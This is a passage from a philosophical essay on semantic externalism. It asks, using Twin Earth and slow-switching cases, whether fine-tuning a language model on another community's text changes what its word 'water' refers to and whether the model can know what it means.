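Oscar's word "water" might instead refer to anything that is either H2O or XYZ. Philosophers call such a concept disjunctive. Bernecker briefly considers it for the period just after the move, when the traveler has dealt with both liquids without telling them apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia also mentions it as a possible long-term result, in which Oscar keeps his concept of H2O and adds a disjunctive concept instead of a concept of XYZ.

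Heal's observation about Oscar's mixed samples extends beyond his first few days. Heal (1998) thinks the switch will probably never be complete, and that the traveler ends up confusing two natural kinds. Jackman counts her as a defender of addition, but that doesn't quite fit her own summary, because someone who has confused two things may not have a separate concept of each.

### Partial reference

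Confusion may leave a word without a settled reference. Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) gives the example of "mass" in Newtonian physics. Relativity distinguishes an object's rest mass, which is the same at any speed, from its relativistic mass, which increases with speed. Newtonians said that an object has the same mass for every observer, which is true only of rest mass. They also said that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. The two quantities are almost equal at everyday speeds, so nothing in how Newtonians used the word determined which one it referred to. Field concluded that it referred partially to both, which he called partial denotation.

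To evaluate a sentence that contains such a word, we try each candidate in turn, using the same one throughout the sentence. The sentence is true if it is true on both candidates, false if it is false on both, and neither true nor false if the results differ. Logicians call this supervaluation. Joseph Camp's *Précis of Confusion* (2007) attributes this approach to Field and discusses a boy who mistakes two ants for one. Camp argues that this mistake isn't a false belief about a particular ant.

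Partial reference and a disjunctive concept are easy to confuse because each involves both liquids, but they differ on whether the sentence "Earth and Twin Earth both have water" is true. If "water" means H2O or XYZ, the sentence is true. If "water" refers partially to each, the sentence is false, because it is false on both candidates. Twin Earth has no H2O, and Earth has no XYZ.

One could also say that a confused word refers to nothing. *Confused Terms in Ordinary Language* (2020) reports that ordinary speakers, when asked about the truth of sentences containing confused names, took the names to be capable of referring to one or more objects. This is evidence about how people understand names, so it is only a weak reason to say the same about "water" in a model's output.

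### Water with gin

Heal discusses a single remark that shows how hard the choice is. Long after the move, Oscar says that water is the only thing he drinks now, but that many years ago he drank water fortified with gin. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out two arguments about what he means:

1. The first "water" is about what Oscar drinks on Twin Earth, so it refers to XYZ. The second has the same content as the first. So the second refers to XYZ too.
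2. The second "water" is about what Oscar drank on Earth, so it refers to H2O. The first has the same content as the second. So the first refers to H2O too.

It isn't clear why either argument should take priority, and Heal thinks the second may give the better reading for some purposes.

If both occurrences of "water" refer to XYZ, Oscar is wrong about the gin, and if both refer to H2O, he is wrong about what he drinks now. Yet his remark sounds true. Both arguments rely on the premise that "water" has the same content both times, which a defender of addition can reject. The first occurrence then refers to XYZ, the second refers to H2O, and Oscar is right. The remark is also true if "water" expresses a disjunctive concept both times, which is compatible with the premise.

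Partial reference gives an odder result. Each half of the remark is true if the word refers to one liquid and false if it refers to the other, so neither half is true or false. But the whole remark is false, because one half is false whichever liquid the word refers to.

The addition view has its own problem if Oscar uses a pronoun. Suppose he says, "I drink only water now, but years ago I drank it with gin." The word "it" takes its reference from the one occurrence of "water", so the two halves can't be about different liquids. Only the disjunctive concept makes this version true. Most people would hear no difference between the two versions, which is some evidence that our sense of their truth doesn't track a change of concept mid-sentence.

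### Three prompts

We can now ask the fine-tuned model three questions. For two of them, each corpus must report something the other omits. Suppose the Earth corpus describes a siege of the town of Ostley, and the Twin Earth corpus describes a flood on the river Aldern. (We invented both names.) Because events on the two planets run parallel, each planet had its own siege and flood, but each name reached the model from only one planet.

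- Asked about Earth history, namely why Ostley surrendered, the model answers that the besiegers cut off the town's water.
- Asked what happened when the Aldern flooded, it answers that the water rose four meters overnight.
- Asked what happens to water when it freezes, it answers that water expands.

For each outcome, the table shows what "water" refers to in each answer and whether the answer is true, assuming that the corpora describe the siege and the flood correctly and that both liquids expand when they freeze.

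| Outcome | Siege of Ostley | Flood on the Aldern | Freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | XYZ; false | XYZ; true | XYZ; true |
| Addition, with the name in the prompt as the cue | H2O; true | XYZ; true | One of the two, but the cue doesn't say which; true |
| Disjunctive concept | Either liquid; true | Either liquid; true | Either liquid; true |
| Partial reference | Partially both; neither true nor false | Partially both; neither true nor false | Partially both; true |

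If fine-tuning hadn't changed the reference at all, the siege answer would be true and the flood answer false.

The model's words are the same in every row, so we can't tell from its answers which outcome has occurred. Someone who knew the histories of both planets would probably call all three answers true, which favors addition or a disjunctive concept. Whether this should count as evidence depends on why we usually prefer interpretations that make people right. If the reason is that people have beliefs and mostly form them sensibly, the preference may not extend to a model.

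Heal's two arguments apply again if the model covers both events in one answer, such as "Ostley had too little water and the towns on the Aldern had too much." We could start with either place and take "water" to refer to its liquid in both parts of the sentence. In Oscar's case, the first argument might seem stronger because he can point to what is in his glass as he speaks. The model can't point to a sample, so neither argument is stronger in its case.

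### Do two habits make two concepts?

On the addition view, the model uses one concept for the siege and another for the flood. Variation in the model's use of "water" across contexts isn't enough to show this. A model trained only on Earth text also writes differently about water in kettles and water in baptism, and nobody concludes that it has a separate concept for each.

A speaker can also have two concepts without using the word in two ways. On the addition view, Oscar has had two concepts for years, yet he applies the word in the same way to whatever is in front of him. The concepts are distinct because they have different histories. Burge holds that memory normally preserves the content of an earlier thought through a causal connection to it, so Oscar's memory of his boyhood swim is still about swimming in H2O.

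The model has something a little like this. Its stored details about the siege come from Earth text, those about the flood come from Twin Earth text, and each answer relies on one of these sets. But both answers also rely on the same general habits with "water". The addition view therefore fits the model's details about particular events better than it fits the word itself.

The view fits least well when the new corpus teaches the model nothing, because the model then gains nothing that could be a second concept. At most, its old habits now have a second history. This looks more like Field's case, in which a single practice of using "mass" was connected to two quantities that its users never distinguished, though someone might still call it two concepts.

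Gibbons doubts that an old concept could disappear, but this doubt is weaker for models than for people because fine-tuning can overwrite what a model has learned. Still, forgetting what a word used to refer to doesn't make it refer to something new, so what happens inside the model doesn't support the replacement view. That view has to rely on a rule that the model's present surroundings determine what its words refer to.

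### One token, two words

Perhaps the model has two words that share a token, rather than one word with two meanings. To decide, we need to know what makes two uses of "water" uses of the same word. *‘Water’ and ‘Water’* surveys the main proposals.

The first is that they are the same word if they have the same meaning. This would settle the matter, since a difference in reference would always produce a second word. But it would also make "doctor" and "physician" a single word, and Miller knows of nobody working on the nature of words who defends this view.

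Another proposal identifies words by their sound or spelling. Miller objects that nobody pronounces a word exactly the same way twice, so Oscar would be using a different word whenever he had a cold. Written words vary too. Many tokenizers give "Water" at the start of a sentence a different token from "water" in the middle, but no one thinks the capital letter creates a new word. Since one word can have two tokens, we can't assume that one token is always one word.

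Several philosophers say instead that two uses belong to the same word if both go back to the same first use. By this standard, the planets have different words, because people on each one coined "water" separately, however similar the two events were. David Kaplan adds that the speaker must intend to repeat the word, which would exclude a model without intentions. Nominalists think that only particular uses exist, some of which resemble each other, so they would not say that two uses are literally the same word.

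The appeal to origins is the most interesting for our case because it implies that developers have put two words under one token. But when the model writes "water" in its answer about freezing, it is still unclear which word it has written, since its output traces back to the first uses of both. Miller notes that some versions of the theory allow a word to have two origins, in which case the model may have merged the planets' words into one. That word would still have two causal chains, and we would have no rule for choosing between them.

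We also can't tell how many meanings a word has from its origin. In a footnote, Miller imagines that the liquid on Earth changes from H2O to XYZ and nobody notices. Uses from before and after the change go back to the same first use, so there may be only one word, even if its reference changes. In Jackman's more ordinary example, someone who emigrates from Britain to the United States may not realize that "robin" names a different bird there. Americans inherited the word from British English, so by origin it is one word for two birds. If people from Earth had settled Twin Earth and brought their language, "water" would likewise be one word for two liquids. That shared origin wouldn't make it any easier to say what the model's word refers to.

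### Which commitments matter most

The addition view needs a rule for determining which meaning is in use on a given occasion, and Bernecker has criticized it for lacking one. Jackman tries to supply one. He begins with a principle about a speaker's commitments, his term for the things she accepts. When her commitments can't all be true, we should interpret her words so as to preserve the ones she would keep if she noticed the conflict.

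Which ones she would keep can depend on what she is doing. Jackman imagines a boy called Frank, who has freckles and has just covered his school in graffiti. A speaker who doesn't know that Frank is adopted says that the principal should call his mother, and that he probably gets his freckles from his mother. In the first remark, "mother" refers to the woman who is raising Frank, because bringing up a child is the part of being a mother that matters most there. Passing on genes matters more in the remark about freckles, so there the word refers to his biological mother. Jackman doesn't think the speaker needs two entries for "mother" in her mental dictionary, because she may never have heard of a case in which different women fill the two roles.

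Jackman's traveler, John, moves to Twin Earth at 12 and is now 52. John says he remembers swimming in Lake Ontario and finding the water freezing. If he is only reminiscing, his commitments about that day matter most, and "water" refers to H2O. If he and his family are deciding whether to swim in a particular lake on vacation, what he knows about the local lakes and his children's dislike of cold water matters more, and the word probably refers to XYZ. If he says that since the age of seven he has felt off all day unless he splashes cold water on his face in the morning, he may mean any liquid that does what water does, which includes both H2O and XYZ. On Jackman's account, the H2O reading becomes rarer the longer John lives on Twin Earth, but the old commitments never simply disappear.

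Jackman's account therefore allows three of the outcomes to occur in the same speaker. John's word sometimes refers as the replacement view predicts, sometimes expresses his old concept, and sometimes covers both liquids. The account is also compatible with partial reference, since Jackman allows that two conflicting commitments may matter equally, in which case we have no firm idea what the speaker is referring to.

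Jackman uses an example from Keith Donnellan to argue against the simpler rule in the table, on which the source of the information in an answer determines what its words refer to. A student talks for an hour at a party to a man he mistakes for the famous philosopher J. L. Aston-Martin. The next day he tells his seminar that he met Aston-Martin. The name refers to the philosopher here, because the remark has a point only if it is about him, so the remark is false. Later the student tells friends that someone tripped over Aston-Martin's feet, and now the name refers to the man at the party. Both remarks draw on the same evening, so their source can't explain why the name refers to different people.

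On this view, the purpose of a question would help determine what the model's words refer to. Suppose a user on Twin Earth writes that her village has only one well and asks how long its water would last if the village rationed it as Ostley did. The model draws on what it learned about Ostley's siege on Earth, but the user wants to know about XYZ. On the source rule, "water" in the answer refers to H2O, or changes its reference halfway through. On Jackman's approach, it could refer to XYZ throughout. His reading seems better here, though much of its appeal comes from what the user wants.

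That makes his account hard to apply to models, because it gives authority to the speaker's commitments, not the listener's. We could try to find out which commitments matter most to the model by telling it about the two liquids and asking which of its earlier statements it would withdraw. But the result might depend on how we worded the question, and it isn't clear that predicting text amounts to holding a commitment. If the model has no commitments, the rule doesn't apply. If it does, most of those about water are general and true of both liquids, so they don't conflict and the rule doesn't determine whether "water" refers to H2O or XYZ.

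### Where a model lives

Sanford Goldberg offers more practical guidance. As the Stanford Encyclopedia reports, he thinks we should normally interpret a traveler according to his current environment, but he recognizes exceptions:

- The traveler has only just arrived.
- His reason for a belief makes sense only if we interpret him according to the old environment.
- He intends to report a particular event from memory, and the event took place in the old environment.

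Goldberg adds a test to the second and third exceptions. Either one overrides the default if the traveler, once told about the switch, would reject the interpretation based on his new environment. Jackman says these rules give much the same results as his own account but don't explain why the meanings are distributed that way.

The default is easy to apply to Oscar because the liquid in his tap, the people he talks to and the people he learned his latest words from are all on Twin Earth. A model's circumstances can be split between planets. The people who wrote its fine-tuning text might live on Twin Earth, its developers on Earth and its users on both. The location of its computers seems irrelevant, even if the local liquid cools them.

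One could say that the model's environment is where its most recent training text comes from. Fine-tuning would then matter for the model as the move does for Oscar, and "water" would refer to XYZ by default. But once training ends, the people who wrote that text don't answer the model, correct it or notice if its usage drifts. Oscar's neighbors do all of these things, which is a large part of why we interpret him by their standards.

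The users are a better match for the neighbors, since they ask the model for things and complain about the answers. However, a single model can answer users on both planets at the same time, so its "water" would have no single reference. Fine-tuning would also no longer explain what the word refers to, just as it doesn't when a word takes its reference from a user's message.

Choosing the developers' planet would bring us close to Wheeler's view that designers' intentions determine reference. This choice works best when the developers have a definite audience in mind. If they want the model to be useful to whoever pays for it, following their intentions means choosing the users' planet.

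Goldberg's exceptions are also hard to apply to the model. It may not intend to report an event, although an answer about the siege resembles such a report. Any grounds it has for that answer come from Earth text, so the second exception may apply. But whether it would reject the Twin Earth interpretation depends on how it would respond if told about the switch, and the copy fine-tuned on the Earth doubles would respond in exactly the same way.

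### Back on Earth

Suppose the developers now bring the fine-tuned model back to Earth and offer it only to people there. When a person like Oscar makes this return trip, externalists expect his "water" to keep referring to XYZ until he has settled in again. Goldberg's exception for new arrivals leads to the same delay.

But if the developers don't train the model any further, its parameters stay fixed and it never adapts to Earth, however many conversations it has there. If the exception for new arrivals depends on how much the traveler has adapted, it applies to this model permanently. If it depends only on time, the reference of "water" changes after some number of weeks even though the model hasn't changed. Neither result is attractive, but the first is at least consistent with the idea that a switch requires the speaker to acquire something from the new environment.

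The difference would be hard to notice in conversation. A woman who lives beside Earth's River Aldern might ask the model how high the water rose in the flood. The model answers "four meters", using a report about the river on Twin Earth. Her own river also rose four meters, because events on the two planets run parallel. If we interpret the answer by the model's training, it is about a different river and a different liquid, and the woman has formed a true belief about her own river by luck. If we interpret it by her environment, the answer is true of her river, but the model gave it because of a flood on another planet.

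Suppose developers take the model that was trained on British text and then fine-tuned on American text, and offer it in Britain. A British cook asks what chicory looks like, and the model says that it has curly leaves. This is true in the usage of the fine-tuning corpus but false in hers, because she calls the pale heads chicory. She will misunderstand the answer, which could affect what she cooks.

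Goldberg's second exception works well here. The statement is reasonable only in the American sense, so we should interpret it that way, as long as the model would reject the British interpretation if someone explained the difference. We can then say that the model and the cook misunderstood each other, which describes the mistake better than saying the model has a false belief about British chicory. We can't choose an interpretation of "water" this way, because everything the model learned about the liquid on one planet would be just as reasonable to say about the liquid on the other.

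### Rules made for people

All these proposals start from what we would say about a human traveler, and the same rules may not apply to a model. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, argue that an AI system could have contents that no human has, and that the facts that determine its contents could differ from those that determine ours. In their earlier book they adapted theories of human content, but here they explore whether AI needs a different kind of theory.

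Cappelen and Dever give the example of a system that searches medical records, weather data, traffic records and much else to find out why people in a community are dying younger. It identifies a factor shared by some hospital patients, a flock of migrating birds and a recent area of high pressure. This factor may not be a disease or fit any other category we have. If the system reported its finding in English, we couldn't assume that its words had their usual meanings. Cappelen and Dever make the same point about GPT-3, whose sentences have the form of English but which could be using our words to express contents of its own.

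On this view, there might be outcomes beyond our four. The model's "water" could have a content coarser than anything people on either planet mean by the word. Cappelen and Dever consider such contents and suggest how people could still communicate with the system. If the content of the model's word is a less detailed version of several of ours, we can pair it with one of them. An Earth reader would take "water expands when it freezes" as a statement about H2O, and a Twin Earth reader would take it as a statement about XYZ. Each would learn something true, although neither would have translated the sentence exactly.

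This is an appealing description of the freezing answer. It resembles the disjunctive outcome but doesn't require the model's content to combine two human concepts, which would be strange when neither corpus distinguishes the liquids. However, a coarse content seems just as suitable for a model trained only on Earth text, since that model doesn't distinguish the liquids either. If its "water" was coarse from the start, fine-tuning on Twin Earth text didn't switch anything. Accepting this description would also mean giving up Chalmers's suggestion that the reference of a model's words could depend on its environment much as ours does.

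Cappelen and Dever describe their paper as exploratory and mainly aim to show that such contents are possible. We still need a reason to think that a particular model has them. The data-mining system provides one, because no human category matches the way it sorts things. A model that predicts "water" wherever people would write it provides no such reason, so we have more reason to attribute a human meaning to it, even if we can't say which planet's.

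## Whether the model can know what its words mean after the switch

Suppose fine-tuning on the Twin Earth corpus changed the reference, so that the model's "water" now refers to XYZ. If a user asks what the model means by the word, it will probably describe a clear liquid that falls as rain, as it would have before. Philosophers have argued since the late 1980s about whether Oscar knows what he means by "water" after a similar switch, but applying their arguments to the model is new.

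### The argument from the armchair

Boghossian (1989), in *Content and self-knowledge*, argued that if a thought's relations to other things determine its content, we could not know our own minds. The knowledge in dispute is "armchair" knowledge, which a person can get by reflection, without investigating the world. Applied to Oscar after his move, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

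1. Oscar can't tell from the armchair whether his thought is about H2O or XYZ.
2. To know what he is thinking, he must be able to tell it from the relevant alternatives.
3. Secret agents really did move him between planets, so the thought about H2O is a relevant alternative.
4. Therefore, Oscar doesn't know from the armchair what he is thinking.

Gallegos (2015) points out in *Why Privileged Self-Knowledge and Content Externalism Are Compatible* that Boghossian offered the argument as a puzzle about how self-knowledge is possible. Boghossian did not accept that people are ignorant of their own thoughts.

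The second premise draws on cases like one that Mulnix describes. Henry is driving through the country and sees a barn at close range in good light. Normally he would know that it was a barn. But if the area is full of fake barns and he happens to be looking at a real one, he is right by luck and doesn't know that it is a barn. He can't tell real barns from fakes in either case, but this only keeps him from knowing when there are fakes around.

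Gallegos objects that Boghossian begins with a kind of self-knowledge that allows for mistakes and then demands a kind that excludes them. But the second premise doesn't seem to require infallibility, since someone who can rule out the relevant alternatives may still make other mistakes.

The first premise is easier to establish for the model than for Oscar, who can take a sample to a chemist. The copy fine-tuned on the Twin Earth corpus has the same parameters as the one fine-tuned on the Earth doubles. If the Twin Earth copy answered that its word had switched, the Earth copy would give the same answer and be wrong. The model therefore cannot distinguish the two histories using its parameters alone.

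### Judgments that make themselves true

Burge's reply concerns judgments such as "I am now thinking that water is wet". Oscar can't make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, so making it is enough to make it true. Philosophers call such judgments self-verifying. On Earth, Oscar judges that he is having a thought about H2O, and after the switch he judges that he is having a thought about XYZ. Both judgments are true.

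Oscar can't mistake one thought for the other because he doesn't identify his thought by inspecting it. Mulnix quotes Burge's description of the thought as "thought and thought about in the same mental act". Whatever determines the content of the thought also determines the content of the judgment about it. If Burge is right, the second premise is false, because Oscar can know what he is thinking without being able to tell the thought from its twin.

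The reply covers very little of what we ordinarily call self-knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it applies only to a thought the person is having at that moment, and "thinking" here means having the content in mind, with no particular attitude toward it. Mulnix gives the example of someone who judges that she fears that writing requires concentration. She can make that judgment without having the fear.

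Even within these limits, being right may not amount to knowing. Boghossian objected that self-knowledge is normally an achievement. We can learn more about our own minds by paying attention, but attention can't improve a judgment that is automatically true. For example, a hiker lost in fog is right when she says "I am here", but she still doesn't know where she is.

Burge answers that our right to such judgments rests on critical reasoning, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*. A person can't evaluate her reasons without knowing what they are, so if she reasons critically, she is entitled to her judgments about her own thoughts. Burge holds that Oscar keeps this entitlement through a slow switch, though the supplement notes that it isn't obvious why he would. Burge's answer may explain why Oscar's judgment counts as knowledge,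 but it doesn't give Oscar a way to find out which liquid he is thinking about.

Burge's reply requires a judgment that contains the thought it is about. A model can produce the sentence "I am now thinking that water is wet", but that sentence contains only the words "water is wet". If the model has no thoughts, the sentence is false when the model produces it, assuming that "I" refers to the model. If the model does have thoughts, and one of them can contain another in this way, it is right about its present thought both before and after fine-tuning.

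Gibbons (1996), in *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, proposes a version in which a conscious thought causes the belief that one is having it, and the belief inherits its content from the thought. The thought and the belief therefore don't have to be a single act. He compares this to someone walking around the kitchen looking for water. Her walking counts as looking for water because a desire for water caused it, and she doesn't have to examine the desire first.

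This version may suit a model better, since one internal state of a model can cause another. But Gibbons admits he can't say which kinds of causation pass on content. Until someone can, evidence that one state in the model causes another won't show that the later state is about the earlier one.

### Knowing a content and comparing contents

Falvey and Owens (1994), whose argument Gallegos sets out, distinguish two things a person might know by introspection: the content of a thought, and whether any two of her thoughts have the same content. They concede that externalism conflicts with the second kind of knowledge. Oscar can't tell whether today's thought about water has the same content as one he had ten years ago, but in their view he can still know the content of each thought when he has it.

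To defend this, they ask what the person would have believed if the alternative had been true. Suppose Susan is on Earth, thinking that water is a liquid. If she had been on Twin Earth with Twin Earth concepts, she would have been thinking about XYZ and would have correctly believed that she was. She wouldn't have falsely believed that she was thinking about H2O.

Gibbons makes the same point with ducks. You see a real duck on a pond that also has decoys. If the decoys are lifelike, you don't know that it's a duck, because you would have believed a decoy was a duck too. If they are crude, you do know, even if you never consider decoys. Gibbons thinks Oscar is like the person with the crude decoys, because a different thought would have led him to a different belief, which would also have been true.

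The comparison leaves out the important ability to tell things apart, which the person with the crude decoys has and Oscar lacks. She can sort ducks from decoys if asked. Oscar's beliefs about his thoughts change along with the thoughts, but he can't notice the change or use it to sort anything. He still avoids error, so the dispute is partly about whether "ruling out an alternative" requires avoiding error or telling things apart.

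Morvarid, whom Gallegos discusses, argues that knowledge doesn't require telling things apart. For example, Oscar sees a girl named Judy sitting on a chair, but he couldn't tell her from her identical twin, Trudy, who lives nearby. Morvarid thinks Oscar still knows of Judy that *she* is sitting there. That is plausible while he is looking at her, but it is less helpful if someone wants to know which twin it was.

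The model can't compare what a word means in two different uses. If it were asked about the siege of Ostley on Earth and the Aldern flood on Twin Earth, and then whether "water" meant the same in both answers, it would presumably say yes, which is wrong on the addition view.

The model can know each content separately only if it has beliefs about its words, which the test assumes. Dictionaries on both planets could print "'Water' refers to water", and the sentence would be true in each. It would also have been true if the local liquid had been different. But this wouldn't show that the dictionaries know what "water" means. If the model only produces sentences, passing the test wouldn't show that it knows what its words mean either.

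### Scheduled switches

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Warfield objected to Boghossian in 1992 that most people are never switched between planets. A merely possible switch is not a relevant alternative, any more than a merely possible fake barn is, so people who haven't been switched can know their thoughts without ruling it out. Travelers like Oscar may lack this knowledge, but their case doesn't show that externalism and self-knowledge are incompatible.

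Ludlow answered that switches are common, and gave "chicory" as one example. If speakers often pass between groups that use a word differently, the alternative is relevant even to someone whose word hasn't changed. Warfield replied that this doesn't prove incompatibility, because people in some other possible world might have stable surroundings and know their own thoughts. His logic is right, but his reply doesn't address Ludlow's worry, which was whether we have this knowledge in the actual world.

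A more useful objection to Ludlow is that many everyday changes of company may not last long enough to alter what a word refers to. A British cook who spends one evening with Americans still means the pale heads by "chicory".

For a model, however, further training is ordinary, and developers plan it in advance. Suppose a model has had only pretraining, and its developers plan to train it on the Twin Earth corpus next month. The plan makes it likely that the model's "water" *will* refer to XYZ, but it doesn't follow that the model must rule out XYZ as what the word refers to *now*. Similarly, a traveler who has bought a ticket to Twin Earth can know what she is thinking before she leaves.

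The alternative is harder to dismiss when there are many copies. Suppose developers make ten copies of the pretrained model and fine-tune nine of them on a Twin Earth corpus that teaches them nothing new. The tenth copy still uses "water" to refer to H2O, but it answers questions about water much as the others do and can't tell that it isn't one of them. It is like Henry in front of the only real barn. The developers' plan therefore becomes relevant once the model can't tell whether they have already carried it out.

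Frequent fine-tuning is not enough, though, because the new text must also use the word for a different thing. No developer has text by people who drink XYZ, so Warfield's reply still holds for "water" in every actual model. It is weaker for "chicory" and any other word that different groups of writers use for different things.

If developers constantly switched a model between such corpora, its words might never refer to one kind. Mulnix cites Sarah Sawyer's suggestion that if duplicate substances were commonplace, our terms for them might be purely descriptive. If a model alternated every week between text from different planets, its word "water" might refer to any liquid that does what water does, in which case there would be no switch for the model to detect.

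### "My word 'water' refers to water"

"My word 'water' refers to water" is true when the model says it, whichever planet its text came from. The quoted word and the final word both refer to H2O before fine-tuning and to XYZ after the switch. The sentence is also true if "water" refers partially to both liquids, because it is true whether both words are taken to refer to H2O or to XYZ.

A speaker can produce this truth just by writing a word in quotation marks, adding "refers to", and writing the word again. Someone who has no idea what a quoll is can say that "quoll" refers to quolls and be right. The method fails for words that refer to nothing, so those who deny that models' words refer would deny that the model's sentence is true. For everyone else, the model's correct answer is no evidence that it can tell what its word refers to.

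In a similar case of Morvarid's, Oscar sees one of the twins on the chair and decides to call the girl on the chair Sara. He then seems to know that if there is a girl on the chair, Sara is that girl, although he can't say whether she is Judy or Trudy. But if the twins' mother asks which of her daughters is sitting there, answering "Sara" doesn't help her.

The model also can't safely build on its sentence. "A model trained only on Earth text uses 'water' to refer to water" looks just as secure, yet it can become false. People on Twin Earth call their own planet "Earth", so the model's word "Earth" also has two causal chains, and it may not switch at the same time as "water". If "Earth" switches first, the sentence means that a model trained only on Twin Earth text uses "water" to refer to H2O, which is false.

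Gary Ebbs used a mixed case of this kind in a dispute with Anthony Brueckner, as the Stanford Encyclopedia recounts. Ebbs argued that skeptics about self-knowledge undermine their own argument, because they have to rely on sentences such as "If I am on Earth, my saying 'water is scrumptious' expresses the thought that water is scrumptious" while claiming not to know what thoughts their sentences express. Brueckner replied that skeptics can accept the sentence because it seems true on either planet. Ebbs then imagined a "weird world" in which "water" refers to H2O but "Earth" refers to Twin Earth, which makes the sentence false. This combination is far-fetched for a person, but a fine-tuned model might pass through it if its words switch at different rates.

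### Knowing that and knowing what

Parent (2015), in *Externalism and “knowing what” one thinks*, accepts that replies like Burge's show that Oscar can know *that* he is thinking that water is wet. But he objects that Oscar may still not know *what* he is thinking, and the slow-switching argument was about that kind of knowledge. Similarly, a receptionist may know that the next patient is Mr. Ortiz because she has read his name on a list, but not know which of the men in the waiting room he is.

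Parent does not think this defeats externalism. He argues that knowing what one thinks is relative to a purpose. The receptionist knows who the next patient is well enough to call his name. Similarly, if a skeptic challenges Oscar to produce one truth he is certain of, Oscar can answer, "I am thinking that water is wet." He does not thereby know what he is thinking well enough to tell a thought about XYZ from a thought about H2O.

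One could object that this makes self-knowledge too easy, since we can always find a purpose that a speaker's answer serves. Someone who is certain that a sentence is true, but can't say which of two thoughts it expresses, has a strange sort of self-knowledge. Parent's account can accommodate this objection, because it doesn't imply that every purpose is equally important. But it does mean that we can't settle whether Oscar knows what he thinks without saying why we are asking.

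A user on Twin Earth who asks what "water" means before making tea needs to know that it is the clear liquid from the tap. The model can tell her that, so for this purpose we might say that it knows what its word means, if it knows anything. But if a user on Earth wants to know whether the model's report of a flood concerns her own river, the same description doesn't help, because it fits the liquids on both planets and the model can't give a more specific one.

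### Three grades

These replies concern different things that a model might have, and one can have some of them without the others:

| What the model might have | What it requires | Status after the switch | If models have no mental states |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true sentence about its word | The word refers, and the model can quote and repeat it | Still true | Survives, if words can refer without thoughts behind them |
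| A second-order state that contains the first-order one | Thoughts, and thoughts about those thoughts | Still correct about the present thought | Does not survive |
| Discriminating knowledge | A way to tell that the word refers to XYZ and not H2O | Missing, unless the model receives outside information | Does not survive as knowledge, though an ability to sort cases could |

Koch holds that a model's words can refer without mental states, so he should accept only that the model's sentence is true. On his view, Burge's reply doesn't apply to models because they have no thought for a second-order state to contain. Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models' outputs mean anything, so on their view not even the sentence is true.

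Telling things apart doesn't require a mind. A chemical test strip can turn one color in H2O and another in XYZ. Likewise, a model without mental states could label passages by planet if its training had included the labels. The stipulated model's training didn't include them, but the example shows that sorting passages correctly wouldn't prove that a model knew what its words meant.

### Telling the model about its training

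Suppose the developers explain in a prompt that the model learned "water" from people who drink H2O and was then trained further on text by people who drink XYZ. Some philosophers think that giving a human traveler the equivalent information makes it harder for the traveler to know what their words mean, though one might expect it to help.

Sanford Goldberg relies on the principle that a speaker doesn't know the content of her own assertion if she recognizes more than one relevant interpretation of it and has no basis for choosing between them. Oscar recognizes a second interpretation only after someone tells him about the switch, and he can't then exclude it by reflection. Goldberg restricts the argument to cases like this, and Brueckner disputes it even in those cases.

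In the passage Mulnix quotes, Burge allows that a person who learns of the switches may be unable to say whether he was thinking yesterday about water or its twin, and may need to find out what his surroundings were at the time. But Burge insists that nothing the person learns can undermine his judgment about the thought he is having now. How much of his earlier thoughts he can recover is a separate problem.

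Gibbons thinks the news changes Oscar's concepts. Before hearing it, Oscar treated everything he believed about "water" as evidence about a single liquid. Now he has to keep two sets of beliefs apart, and a fact about one liquid no longer counts for or against a belief about the other. Gibbons says Oscar was using neither of these new concepts last year, because he didn't yet distinguish the two liquids. His word did refer to one of them then, but he would have to investigate the world to find out which.

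The model could do something similar within a conversation. After reading the history in its prompt, it might write "Earth water" and "Twin Earth water" and avoid drawing conclusions about one from facts about the other. But its parameters don't change, so it would start a new conversation without that prompt with the single word "water" again. Oscar learns the history once and remembers it, whereas the developers would have to include it in every prompt or train the model on it.

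Even with the history in its prompt, the model would have to work out what its word refers to. The record shows which text came first, how much there was and who wrote it, but inferring a referent from those facts requires a theory of reference, and the available theories disagree. The model would also have to rely on the record being correct. If the developers gave the same prompt to the copy fine-tuned on the Earth doubles, that copy would accept it and draw the same conclusion, even though all its text came from Earth. Any ability the model gains to tell the two cases apart therefore depends on the developers giving each copy the correct history.

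### What the developer knows

Gallegos notes that someone who watched a traveler switch between environments could correct him about his own thoughts, even though people normally defer to a speaker about what she is thinking. Boghossian's account of self-knowledge allows for this. The model's developer is in a similar position. She has the training record and both versions of the weights, so with the correct theory of reference she could work out whether the word's reference had changed.

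The Stanford Encyclopedia, following Alex Byrne, distinguishes *privileged* access to one's own mind, which means being in a better position than anyone else to know it, from *peculiar* access, which means having a special way of knowing it that others lack. If the model has thoughts of the kind Burge describes, it may have peculiar access to them, because only the model can verify such a judgment by making it. But the developer is in a better position to know which liquid the model is thinking about.

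Her advantage comes from the training record, and inspecting the weights adds little. If she lost the labels on the Twin Earth copy and the copy trained on Earth doubles, she could examine every parameter in both and still not learn which copy was connected to XYZ. A model with access to its own training logs could consult them as she does, but it would then be learning about itself in the same way anyone else could.

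The developer also has a word "water", and the armchair argument applies to it too. If agents moved her to Twin Earth long ago, her word might refer to XYZ without her knowing it. But unlike the model, she can compare the history of its word with the history of her own. Suppose she has always lived on Earth and writes in her notes, "The model's word 'water' refers to water." The last word is hers and refers to H2O, so the sentence was true before the switch and is false after it. The model's version, "My word 'water' refers to water", would still be true after the switch, because its last word would have switched too.

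## Memory and reasoning across the two corpora

Burge's self-verifying judgments cover only what Oscar is thinking when he makes them. In his 1989 paper, Boghossian also considers what Oscar knows later and concludes that he never had the knowledge Burge credits him with, even on Earth.

### The memory argument

Suppose Oscar judges, while still on Earth, that he is thinking that water is wet. Years after the move, he looks back on that moment. Kraay gives the argument in Ludlow's wording, which for Oscar comes to this:

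1. If Oscar forgets nothing, then whatever he knew earlier, he knows later.
2. Oscar forgets nothing.
3. Oscar does not know later what he was thinking earlier.
4. Therefore, Oscar did not know it earlier either.

The second premise is a stipulation that nothing has gone wrong in Oscar's brain. The third premise depends on the replacement view, because if Oscar has lost his old concept, he can't think that he once had a thought about H2O.

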